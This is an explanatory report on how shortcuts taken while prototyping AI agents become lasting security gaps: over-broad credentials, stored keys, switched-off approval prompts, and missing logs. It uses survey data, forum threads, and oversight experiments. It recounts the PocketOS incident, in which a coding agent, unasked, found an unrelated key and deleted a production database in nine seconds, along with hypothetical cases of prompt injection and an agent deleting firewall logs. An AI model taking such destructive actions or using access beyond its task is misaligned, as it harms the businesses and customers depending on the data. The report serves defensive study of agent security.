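# How Convenience Shortcuts in Prototyping Become Permanent Safety Gaps in AI Agent Deployments

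## What is a prototyping shortcut, and when has it become permanent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, databases, websites or other systems. The term has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Agents range from a chat assistant that can run a little code to groups of agents that hand work to one another.

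People who build agents usually start with a prototype, a rough version meant only to show whether the idea works. A prototyping shortcut is a control that the builder omits or loosens to get the prototype running, with a stated or assumed plan to restore it later. For example, the builder might give the agent access to everything because working out which permissions it needs would take the rest of the day. The shortcut becomes a permanent gap if it is still in place after its original purpose has ended, in a system that real people or data now depend on.

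### How an agent gets its power

The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the software around the model (the harness) carries it out. The harness contacts the outside system and presents a credential, which is a key, token or other secret string that proves its holder may act. The outside system checks the credential and performs the operation. It has no information about why the model made the request, and anyone else who obtains the credential can use it in the same way.

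Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and systems that it allows. One mailbox key may permit only reading, while another also permits sending and deleting. Scope limits the damage a model can do when it misreads its task or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (a prompt injection). The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injection may do little damage if the agent has a few narrow tools, but a great deal if it can reach the whole file system and the credentials stored there. Telling the model to be careful does not change that limit. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent Claude Code that the software, not the model, enforces permission rules, so written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the software permits.

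Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include agents. The *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) from NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security agency, also limit permissions to the minimum for "pre-approved functions". This condition is hard to apply to a prototype because its builder often does not yet know what the functions will be. Over-permissioning means granting more access than the task needs. Standing access stays valid until someone revokes it, and the alternative is a credential that expires automatically.

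Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Once a developer writes an MCP server for a calendar, for example, any compatible agent can use the calendar through it. The configuration file that lists an agent's servers often also holds their credentials. MCP has controls that limit an agent to particular tools or grant access only once, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that the security of these controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

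Software teams normally keep at least two copies of a system, a staging copy for testing and a live production copy that users depend on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends on its partner blog that permissions be loosest in development, where things change most, tighter in staging, and specific in production.

An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person's consent to an action. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code shows the command before running a project's tests and offers the choice of yes, no, or yes without asking again. The last option saves an allow-rule, which lets the agent take that class of actions without asking. For a shell command, the rule applies to every future session in the same code repository, whereas an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

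### Five kinds of shortcut

Builders take five kinds of shortcuts: they use overly broad credentials, store secrets in files, switch off approvals, fail to separate test and live systems, and leave out logging or review.

The clearest example is a credential that grants too much access. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, describes several versions. A tool that only has to read a database logs in with an identity that can also update, insert and delete. A tool meant to fetch one user's documents uses an account that can open everybody's. In another version, a developer tries a plugin, replaces it with a better one, and never disconnects the first from the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list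 of risks for language model applications to third in the 2026 list. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' view of the threat, which is weaker evidence than a count of incidents.

Storing an agent's key in source code or a configuration file saves the builder from setting up a proper store for secrets. The agent reads the key each time it starts, and anyone with a copy of the file gets the same access. Six government cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. Attackers often target automated pipelines that test and release code, because these need extensive permissions and, as The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) notes, sometimes have credentials written straight into them. Where a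 key is kept does not affect what it allows, so a key with narrow permissions may do little harm even in a public file, and an administrator key still gives administrator access when stored securely.

Developers can switch off approvals to different degrees. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent cannot cause damage. Auto mode is a middle setting between that and manual approval, in which a second model reviews actions instead of a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, so a developer who leaves it on has not loosened anything. It becomes a shortcut if the work calls for a human decision, such as whether to delete customer records, and the developer lets the second model decide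 just to avoid a delay.

The other four kinds of shortcut get worse when test and live systems are not separated. The AWS advice to keep permissions loosest in development is sound only if the development environment cannot reach live systems or data. Once a builder connects the prototype to the production database, perhaps because the test copy has no realistic data, the company's loosest permissions apply to its real records.

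Skipping logging or review is the shortcut with the least visible immediate effect, because the agent runs just as well without a record of its calls or a second person reading its configuration. OWASP classes logging among the measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. Logging also affects whether a shortcut lasts, because logs can be used to narrow permissions later. *Security best practices in IAM*, AWS's guide to identity and access management, describes a tool that examines an account's logged activity and drafts a policy covering the operations actually used. The tool can't do this without a log. An agent with broad permissions can also destroy logs. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has write access across the file system, and it deletes the firewall logs when a malicious insider adds that instruction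 to a request.

### Shortcuts, mistakes and accepted risks

An agent can have too many permissions without anyone having taken a shortcut. The six agencies distinguish misconfiguration, overly broad grants and unintended inheritance of another role's rights as sources of excess access. A right that an agent inherits without anybody noticing is a mistake, and someone has to detect it before it can be fixed. With a shortcut, at least one person knew about the excess access at the time, but nobody followed up to remove it.

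An accepted risk is a gap that someone with authority over the system has examined and decided in writing to live with. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define in policy who owns the risk of an agent, and to build in only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts. A code comment reading "restrict this later" does not meet that standard, because the developer who wrote it usually has no authority to accept the risk for the company.

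Real cases often mix the three. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an organisation gives a support-ticket sorting agent broad access at start-up, which looks like a shortcut, and adds an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, which might be a shortcut or an oversight. The category can also change over time. If an engineer discovers that access was granted by accident and leaves it in place to avoid breaking the next day's demonstration, the mistake has become a shortcut. Telling the categories apart afterwards requires knowing what people intended, which technical records seldom show.

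### Three tests for permanence

Age alone does not settle whether a shortcut has become permanent, though it is the usual yardstick for security debt, the stock of known flaws left unfixed. A broad key can be reasonable for three months of experiments and a permanent gap a week after launch. Three conditions together give a better test:

1. The purpose for which the builder took the shortcut has ended.
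2. Real users or real data now depend on the system.
3. No one has the duty to remove the shortcut, or no date binds the person who does.

A shortcut is not yet permanent while the experiment is still running, because it still serves its original purpose, even if it is risky. If the prototype is no longer used, its key may be dangerous and someone should revoke it, but no service depends on it. The gap is also temporary if a named engineer must replace the key by a set date and someone will check, since a deadline that can slip without anyone asking about it hardly counts.

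Official advice can leave the third condition open. AWS tells customers that they might start with broad permissions while they explore what a workload requires, and can work to reduce them as the use matures. This is a sensible way to learn, and AWS supplies tools for the reduction. But the advice includes no deadline for that work and no specific person responsible for it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of a procurement agent shows how the conditions develop. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at first deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. By the time an attacker takes over a minor tool in the workflow and inherits the agent's access, payments depend on the agent and the organisation has no second review planned.

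### An invented example: the support-ticket agent

In this invented example, a developer at a software company sets aside an afternoon to find out whether an agent could draft replies to customers' support tickets. The help-desk system has 40 operations that a key can allow. The agent needs two of them, reading a ticket and saving a draft reply. The other 38 include issuing refunds, exporting the customer list, deleting accounts and creating new keys. The developer already has an administrator key that allows all 40, and pastes it into the agent's MCP configuration file. The help desk has no staging copy, so the agent works on the live system.

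Either the developer or the administrator who had issued the key could have narrowed its permissions that afternoon. Finding the two operations it needed to allow would have meant reading the documentation and working through some failed calls. The administrator key worked the first time, and no step in the process required anyone to state its purpose.

Two days later the developer demonstrates the agent to the head of support, who is delighted. The afternoon's work has answered the question that prompted it, so its original purpose has ended. Either of them could have required a narrower key before going further. But the demonstration shows only the agent's replies, which would look the same whether the key allowed two operations or 40.

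A pilot follows, with six support staff and real customers. The head of support could have sent it to the security team first, but approves it without doing so. Company policy requires a security review only for new software purchases, and the pilot uses an existing help desk product and an existing key. The developer adds "narrow key after pilot" to the team's task list, under the developer's own name but with no date. Since real customers now depend on the agent and the developer has no deadline, all three conditions hold, and the shortcut is already a permanent gap. Narrowing the key would also be more disruptive now. A wrong guess about the two operations would have taken a few minutes to fix on the first afternoon, but now it would stop six people's work.

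In the fifth month the developer leaves for another job. AWS gives an employee's departure as an example of when to update long-term keys, and a company that followed such a rule would at least have had to review this one. The IT department closes the developer's personal accounts, but the key belongs to the agent, so it isn't on anyone's leaving checklist. The task of closing the gap stays assigned to the developer, the only person who had agreed to do it. The developer's manager could have reassigned the task, and the engineer who inherits the agent could have asked about the key, but after five uneventful months the arrangement looks normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls a process of this sort "normalization of deviance". Even a conscientious successor might only have replaced the key with a new one of the same scope. The developer's copy would then stop working, but the new key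 would still allow all 40 operations.

Then the billing team asks whether the agent could also look up invoices. That takes a third operation, which the key already allows, and the new engineer has it working within the hour. With a narrow key, the first invoice lookup would have failed, and the engineer would have had to explain to an administrator what the agent was for. The broad key produced no error, so the engineer never did. The engineer, the billing manager or the administrator could still narrow the key to three operations, but they would now have to find out what two teams rely on without a log of the agent's calls, because nobody ever turned one on.

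## Why is the broadest permission usually the easiest to grant?

The developer in the support-ticket example kept the administrator key because it worked the first time, while a narrower one would have caused some calls to fail. Real developers also tend to end up with the broad key, sometimes without having chosen it. This happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. As a result, the company was without its current data for about three days in April 2026.

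### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The main source for what the agent did is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a key, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The request deleted the virtual disk that held the production database. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, required no confirmation, and Crane does not say whether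 Cursor had asked anyone to approve the command.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

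Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the data as apparently restored in full. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up any. The deletion had spread to the customer's own backups and made them look unavailable on screen. The post Crane wrote before the recovery therefore overstates the permanent loss, though not the damage to that Saturday's business.

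When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted because, as the software-failure site The Daily WTF points out, a model asked for an explanation produces plausible text from the material in its context. Here that material included the rules, so the model could have written much the same reply whatever had led to the deletion. The access the key gave is easier to establish and matters more here.

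### Two accounts of one token

Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) through Railway's command-line tool. By Crane's account, Railway gave no warning when the token was created that it could also delete volumes, and PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone known. Crane also complains that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything.

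Abdelwahab disputes the broader complaint. Railway did offer narrower tokens, and PocketOS's happened to be the widest kind. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes three types that a user can create in the dashboard, the company's control website:

| Token | What it reaches | Use that Railway suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
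| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Team automation |
| Project | One environment in one project | Deployments |

A fourth route, OAuth, lets an outside application act for a user with permissions the user approves on a consent screen. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the work required.

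The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Railway's three tokens limit where the holder can act, but not what the holder can do there. The writer at The Daily WTF, who does not use Railway, created a project token and was never offered a choice of permissions. The page where the writer created the token determined its scope, and even this token, the narrowest of the three, could do anything within its environment, including deleting volumes.

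Crane is wrong that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment. But Abdelwahab's statement that the right scope existed goes too far if, as seems likely, the domains belonged to live services. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of the company's other projects but still allowed this deletion. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion but could not have managed the live domains. The task needed a token that could only edit domains, and Railway's token page had no such option.

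Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew about the token's excess scope, which would make it a mistake. Leaving a working token in a file was closer to a shortcut. The Daily WTF blames the company for that and for relying on its hosting provider for recent backups. Both criticisms are fair, but Railway is still partly responsible, because a more careful company following the same steps would have received an equally powerful token, even if it had stored it more safely.

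Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately and had no undo. A developer who had only deleted things through the dashboard would have had good reason to believe that Railway's deletions were recoverable.

Railway removed that difference after the incident. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announces the 48-hour delay for API deletions, and Abdelwahab reports that the company now also delays the deletion of backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told a television station that the further improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development beforehand.

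Railway changed less about the tokens themselves. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how users create them, but the current documentation still lists the same three types, and a user who picks "No workspace" from the menu gets the broadest. It also still suggests the account token for local development, although a developer's machine is where a coding agent can read stray files. Railway's newer guidance for agents is stricter. It tells them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It also describes a browser sign-in in which the user picks which projects to share, at one of three access levels, and the access tokens expire after an hour.

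The 48-hour delay makes one kind of excess access less harmful but doesn't reduce the access. Someone who finds an account token today can no longer destroy a volume immediately, but can still reset a database password or change a live setting if the token's owner is allowed to.

### What happens to people who try the narrow token first

Crane never mentions trying a narrower token. Other Railway customers tried one and asked for help on the company's public forum.

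Around January 2026, a user called jjao described in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* an automated job that was meant to create a fresh environment for each proposed code change. The job used a workspace token and failed with the message "Unauthorized", even though jjao owned the workspace. The accepted answer was to use an account token, which worked. For other users, jjao added that most people creating a token would naturally select their workspace, and that the trick was to leave that field blank.

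Other threads end the same way. About a year before the PocketOS incident, martin-carlsson, in *Token for GitHub Action*, received the same advice about an account token. In early 2026 kamihouse, in *RAILWAY_TOKEN not working on cli*, found that a project token could show the project's status but not list projects or link to one, and solved the problem by creating a token with no workspace selected. A reply in *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth* recommends an account token for a job that deploys to staging. If the account's owner can also reach production, that token gives the staging job access to production that it doesn't need.

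Part of the trouble was how people tested their tokens. A common first check is the command "whoami", which shows the logged-in user's name. It works only with account tokens, because the name belongs to a personal account, so a valid workspace or project token fails. The error message doesn't show whether the token is invalid, too narrow for the job, or too narrow only for the check. In jjao's case, the error came from this command, which the job ran before its real work, so it's unclear whether the workspace token was enough for the rest.

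The problem seems to have continued after the deletion. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN returns "Unauthorized"*, a thread apparently from mid-2026, wuguishifu reported that unscoped tokens worked but that the company needed scoped ones to control access. A project token was too narrow to create and remove environments, and the workspace token, which should have worked according to the documentation, kept failing the authorization check. The last reply only repeated that scoped tokens could not run such commands. Using an unscoped token would have been much faster.

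A support forum collects failures, so these threads can't establish how often narrow tokens fail, but they are useful for showing what people do after a failure. In the solved cases, people widened the access. Once the job ran, the thread closed and nobody had a reason to narrow the access again.

GitHub has explained why narrowing permissions is hard even for people who want to do it. Its automated jobs often combine components from several authors, and it is easy to miss a permission that one of them needs. In June 2023, when it released a tool for finding the minimum permissions a job needs, GitHub noted that jobs also take different steps depending on whether the previous step succeeded. A permission used only to report a failure will not show up in a successful test run, so a developer who narrows access after one good run may break the job weeks later, when something else has gone wrong.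 The tool records the requests a job makes to GitHub and can combine the results of several runs, which helps, but someone has to install it and apply its recommendations.

Narrowing a permission takes time, and whoever does it risks being blamed for an outage. Leaving the permission broad usually avoids both problems for that person, and if the excess access causes harm, much of it falls on others. At PocketOS, it fell on rental firms that had never heard of Railway's tokens.

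Sometimes the narrow option costs money or doesn't exist. Until 20 August 2026, Heroku, another hosting service, reserved fine-grained permissions for individual applications for its Enterprise customers (Heroku, 2026). On other plans, a team member's role fixed what that person could do. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that the outside testing services Travis CI and CircleCI asked for read-only access to code on GitHub's rivals. On GitHub, they could request only a token with full access to all of a user's repositories, public and private, because GitHub offered nothing narrower.

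Platforms can make narrow access as easy to grant as broad access. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (July 2026) introduced ready-made token settings for its model-sharing platform, including Read-Only, Inference (running a model) and Full Access. Creating a read-only token now takes as little work as creating one with full access. Instructions can also link to a form with the narrow choice already filled in, so beginners who follow them get the more limited token. Hugging Face published no figures on which presets people pick.

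### What most people do with a default

A default is the setting people get when they make no choice, and GitHub's history shows that it can affect many people. GitHub lets developers define workflows, which are automated jobs that test or release code when, for example, someone submits a change. Each workflow receives a temporary token for the repository, where the project's code is stored. Originally, that token had both read and write access by default, so a malicious or faulty component inside a workflow could alter the code it was supposed to test.

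Koishybayev and colleagues examined the files that define 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories and reported that 99.8% of the workflows were over-privileged. A developer could restrict a workflow's token by adding a "permissions" entry to its file, but only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had one. Of those, 62%, or roughly 560, set the token to read-only.

The 99.8% figure needs careful interpretation. GitHub (2021) introduced the permissions entry in April of that year, and the study selected repositories from activity up to July 2021, so developers had had a few months at most to learn about it. The same update let administrators make read-only the default for a whole repository or organisation. That setting does not appear in the workflow file, so the researchers would have counted such a repository as over-privileged. They also found repositories by looking for activity by GitHub's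 automation account, which favours workflows that change something and may need write access. They classed write access as excessive on the general principle that a testing pipeline should not alter code, without checking what each workflow needed.

These objections don't change the 0.2% figure. Almost nobody had overridden the setting in the file, whatever their reasons. The technology didn't force GitHub's choice, either. GitLab, a competitor, gave its own pipelines no write access to code by default, and developers who wanted it had to set up a separate key. A developer who did nothing therefore got the narrow permission on GitLab and the broad one on GitHub.

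On 2 February 2023, GitHub called its old default too permissive and made the token read-only by default, while letting users switch it back (GitHub, 2023). The change applied only to new accounts and repositories, so existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their current settings unless somebody changed them by hand.

The old default can also apply to projects created after the change, because a new repository inherits the setting of the organisation that owns it. If an organisation joined GitHub in 2020 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates in 2026 still starts with a read-and-write token under the announced rules, while an individual who opens a repository the same day gets a read-only one. An older organisation is also likely to have more code and users to lose.

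GitHub had a practical reason not to switch existing customers to read-only. When it released its monitoring tool four months later, it warned that the switch could break workflows that "just work". It also acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had write access they did not need, only because of the default, though it gave no count. That August, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, likewise reported in *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) that the most popular repositories were failing to manage these permissions.

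### How much of the access goes unused?

An agent often acts with the permissions of the person who set it up, so the permissions people already hold matter even if nobody grants the agent new ones. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data security firm Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions. It found that workers used 4% of their application permissions over 90 days. The study covered human workers and did not measure agents.

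A permission here means the ability to take one kind of action on one kind of item. A worker who may read 500 sales records and opens only one counts as having used that permission in full. The 96% therefore covers only permissions that people never used, and it understates how much access goes unused. But it also overstates how much access people could do without, because a permission that an accountant needs only at the end of the financial year counts as unused in most 90-day periods.

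Most of the 96% of permissions that went unused seem to belong to idle accounts. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the three-month period, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If that 17% covers all active users taken together, then of every 100 permissions granted, active users held about 24 (the 4 that were used, divided by 0.17), and the other 76 belonged to people who did nothing in the application. Removing idle accounts would eliminate those 76 without anyone having to work out what a job requires.

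For an agent working on behalf of an active employee, 17% is the better guide. Even at that rate, the agent inherits about five permissions the employee did not use that quarter for every one they did. Some of these are dangerous, since 31% of workers in the study could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso says organisations grant broad access to avoid blocking work, which is plausible, but the study did not test this. A more concrete cause appears in the Salesforce customer databases it examined, where companies handled more than 80% of access through profiles, which are fixed bundles of many permissions. Salesforce recommends smaller sets, but an administrator who wants to give a colleague one permission will often find it quickest to assign the whole bundle.

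Oso sells software for managing permissions, and its chief executive, Graham Neray, strongly expected this result, according to *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*. The sample comes from companies that already pay for tools to control access, so permissions at other companies may well be worse.

Tools that agents use through MCP raise a similar problem for the computers they run on. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public directory for functions that reach sensitive parts of a computer. They found network functions in 1,438 of them (56%), functions that run other programs or control the system in 1,237 (48%), and functions that read or write files in 613 (24%).

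These counts show what the code contains, and a function's presence doesn't make it excessive. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network. The way people install these tools is more telling. A phone app needs its owner's permission to use the camera or location, but MCP servers usually run directly on the user's computer with few barriers. One blog-publishing tool in the study could run other programs and copy files without restriction, so anyone who installed it to publish posts gave it those abilities too. Li and colleagues also warn that the least popular tools account for most of the risky functions, but that may only reflect how many tools in the directory are unpopular.

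Asking people to approve each item separately does not eliminate excess permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share with other services. The researchers deliberately included data that the task did not need in a quarter of the permission questions. They warned participants that this might happen and asked them about privacy at the start, and both steps should have made participants more careful.

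Over-permissioning was still much more common than under-permissioning, and 97% of participants did it at least once. They agreed to share unneeded data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. The scenarios were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and involved personal data, so these percentages do not carry over to developers handing out keys.

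The pattern across types of data may carry over better. When a task didn't need the name of an online workspace, participants still shared it in 89% of instances, perhaps because they couldn't tell what it was for and saw no harm in sharing it. But they refused to share social security numbers, whose risks are well known, about 46% of the time even when the task required them.

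## What happens to approval prompts after repeated use?

Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment answered one batch of permission questions about an imaginary assistant. Developers using a coding agent make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some start approving without reading. Many also change their settings to see fewer prompts, and a changed setting has a longer effect than a careless click because it stays in force after the task ends.

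### How one "yes" becomes a standing rule

If a developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again" when an agent asks to run a project's tests with `npm test`, Claude Code saves an allow-rule for `npm test *` in a settings file in the project's main folder. The asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code compares each later command with the rules in that file. When the agent chains several commands together, one click can save up to five rules.

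The developer can list and delete these rules from a menu, but colleagues are unlikely to notice them. The blogger haddley notes in *Claude Code (Part 4)* that Claude Code keeps this personal settings file out of the shared copy of the project. In haddley's project, one click on "don't ask again" saved a rule approving every command that starts PowerShell, a program that can run almost any administrative task on a computer.

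How much a rule allows depends on where the asterisk goes. The rule `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it run any command in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. That includes discarding unsaved work and, through one of git's options, starting a different program.

A rule that allows any Python command is broader still, because Python carries out whatever instructions it receives. The agent can write those instructions into a file called `cleanup.py` and run `python cleanup.py`, or put a short program directly into the command. Either way, the command begins with "python", so it matches the rule. The instructions might tidy a folder, delete it, or send its contents to another computer, and the rule allows all three because it checks only the text of the command. Forbidding the usual delete command doesn't help much, since Python can delete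 files without it. Unless the developer has also set up a sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach, the agent can do nearly anything the developer's own account can do.

Even a single approval can authorise more than the person sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. Someone who saves a rule for Python, instead of approving only that command, also accepts every program the agent writes later.

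### What Claude Code users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't establish this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 98 of every 100 prompts were harmless, a developer who judged each one correctly would approve 98%.

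The comparison with plans offers some evidence, but it is limited because people have more reasons to reject a plan. They may find it incomplete or prefer another approach, while a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. The 39% figure does at least show that users are willing to refuse an agent when they can read what it proposes and have an opinion about it.

Saved settings are stronger evidence because people changed them on purpose. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It does not make clear whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to users with a rule, so the share of active users with a rule permitting almost anything was either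 48% or about 24% (48% of 49.5%). Anthropic reports that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many people set up such blanket rules for convenience. That fits a prototyping shortcut, although the data can't show how many users meant to narrow the rule later.

In the August announcement, Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure counts a developer who once saved a rule for running tests the same as one who never sees a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off, which is a more direct measure of unsupervised work. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers this mode acceptable, but it gives no breakdown.

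Experienced users switch approval prompts off more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

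That is a reasonable explanation, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. It is less reassuring about dangerous commands, because the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stepping in also takes time, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The comparison is also limited to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was starting about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the beginning.

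Developers' accounts support both explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

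About 77% of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they wanted the agent to ask each time. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. Saving a rule does this, because it turns a hurried answer into permission for later sessions.

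Nearly 62% of the survey's respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a broad rule can easily grant that access. For example, a rule allowing any Python command lets an agent without a sandbox read every file the developer can read, including files that hold passwords and customer records. The developer would see no prompt reminding them that they had approved the rule.

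*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links these habits to actual incidents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. Because these are all reports of things going wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

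### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode, Claude Code's automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, on the same commands.

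The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
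| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (about 5%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so in this experiment a person clicking through prompts would have added almost no protection beyond the check.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show it, so the two percentages come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt while a more careful tester is still on the twentieth. Part of the drop could therefore reflect which testers got that far rather than habituation.

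Repetition within the session also explains little of the overall failure. If the testers had kept blocking 17% of commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179, only 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. Most people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, but the experiment did not measure that.

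The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no project of their own at risk, and approving a destructive command in a disposable test environment is not obviously a mistake. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers stop in their own projects.

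Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the check's score, though, because in the company's earlier tests, a previous version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes independently about AI tools, still agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts. In his post, also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier conceded that the check was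 "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The announcement also gives evidence from real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are unlikely to be typical.

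### People do better with fewer and clearer prompts

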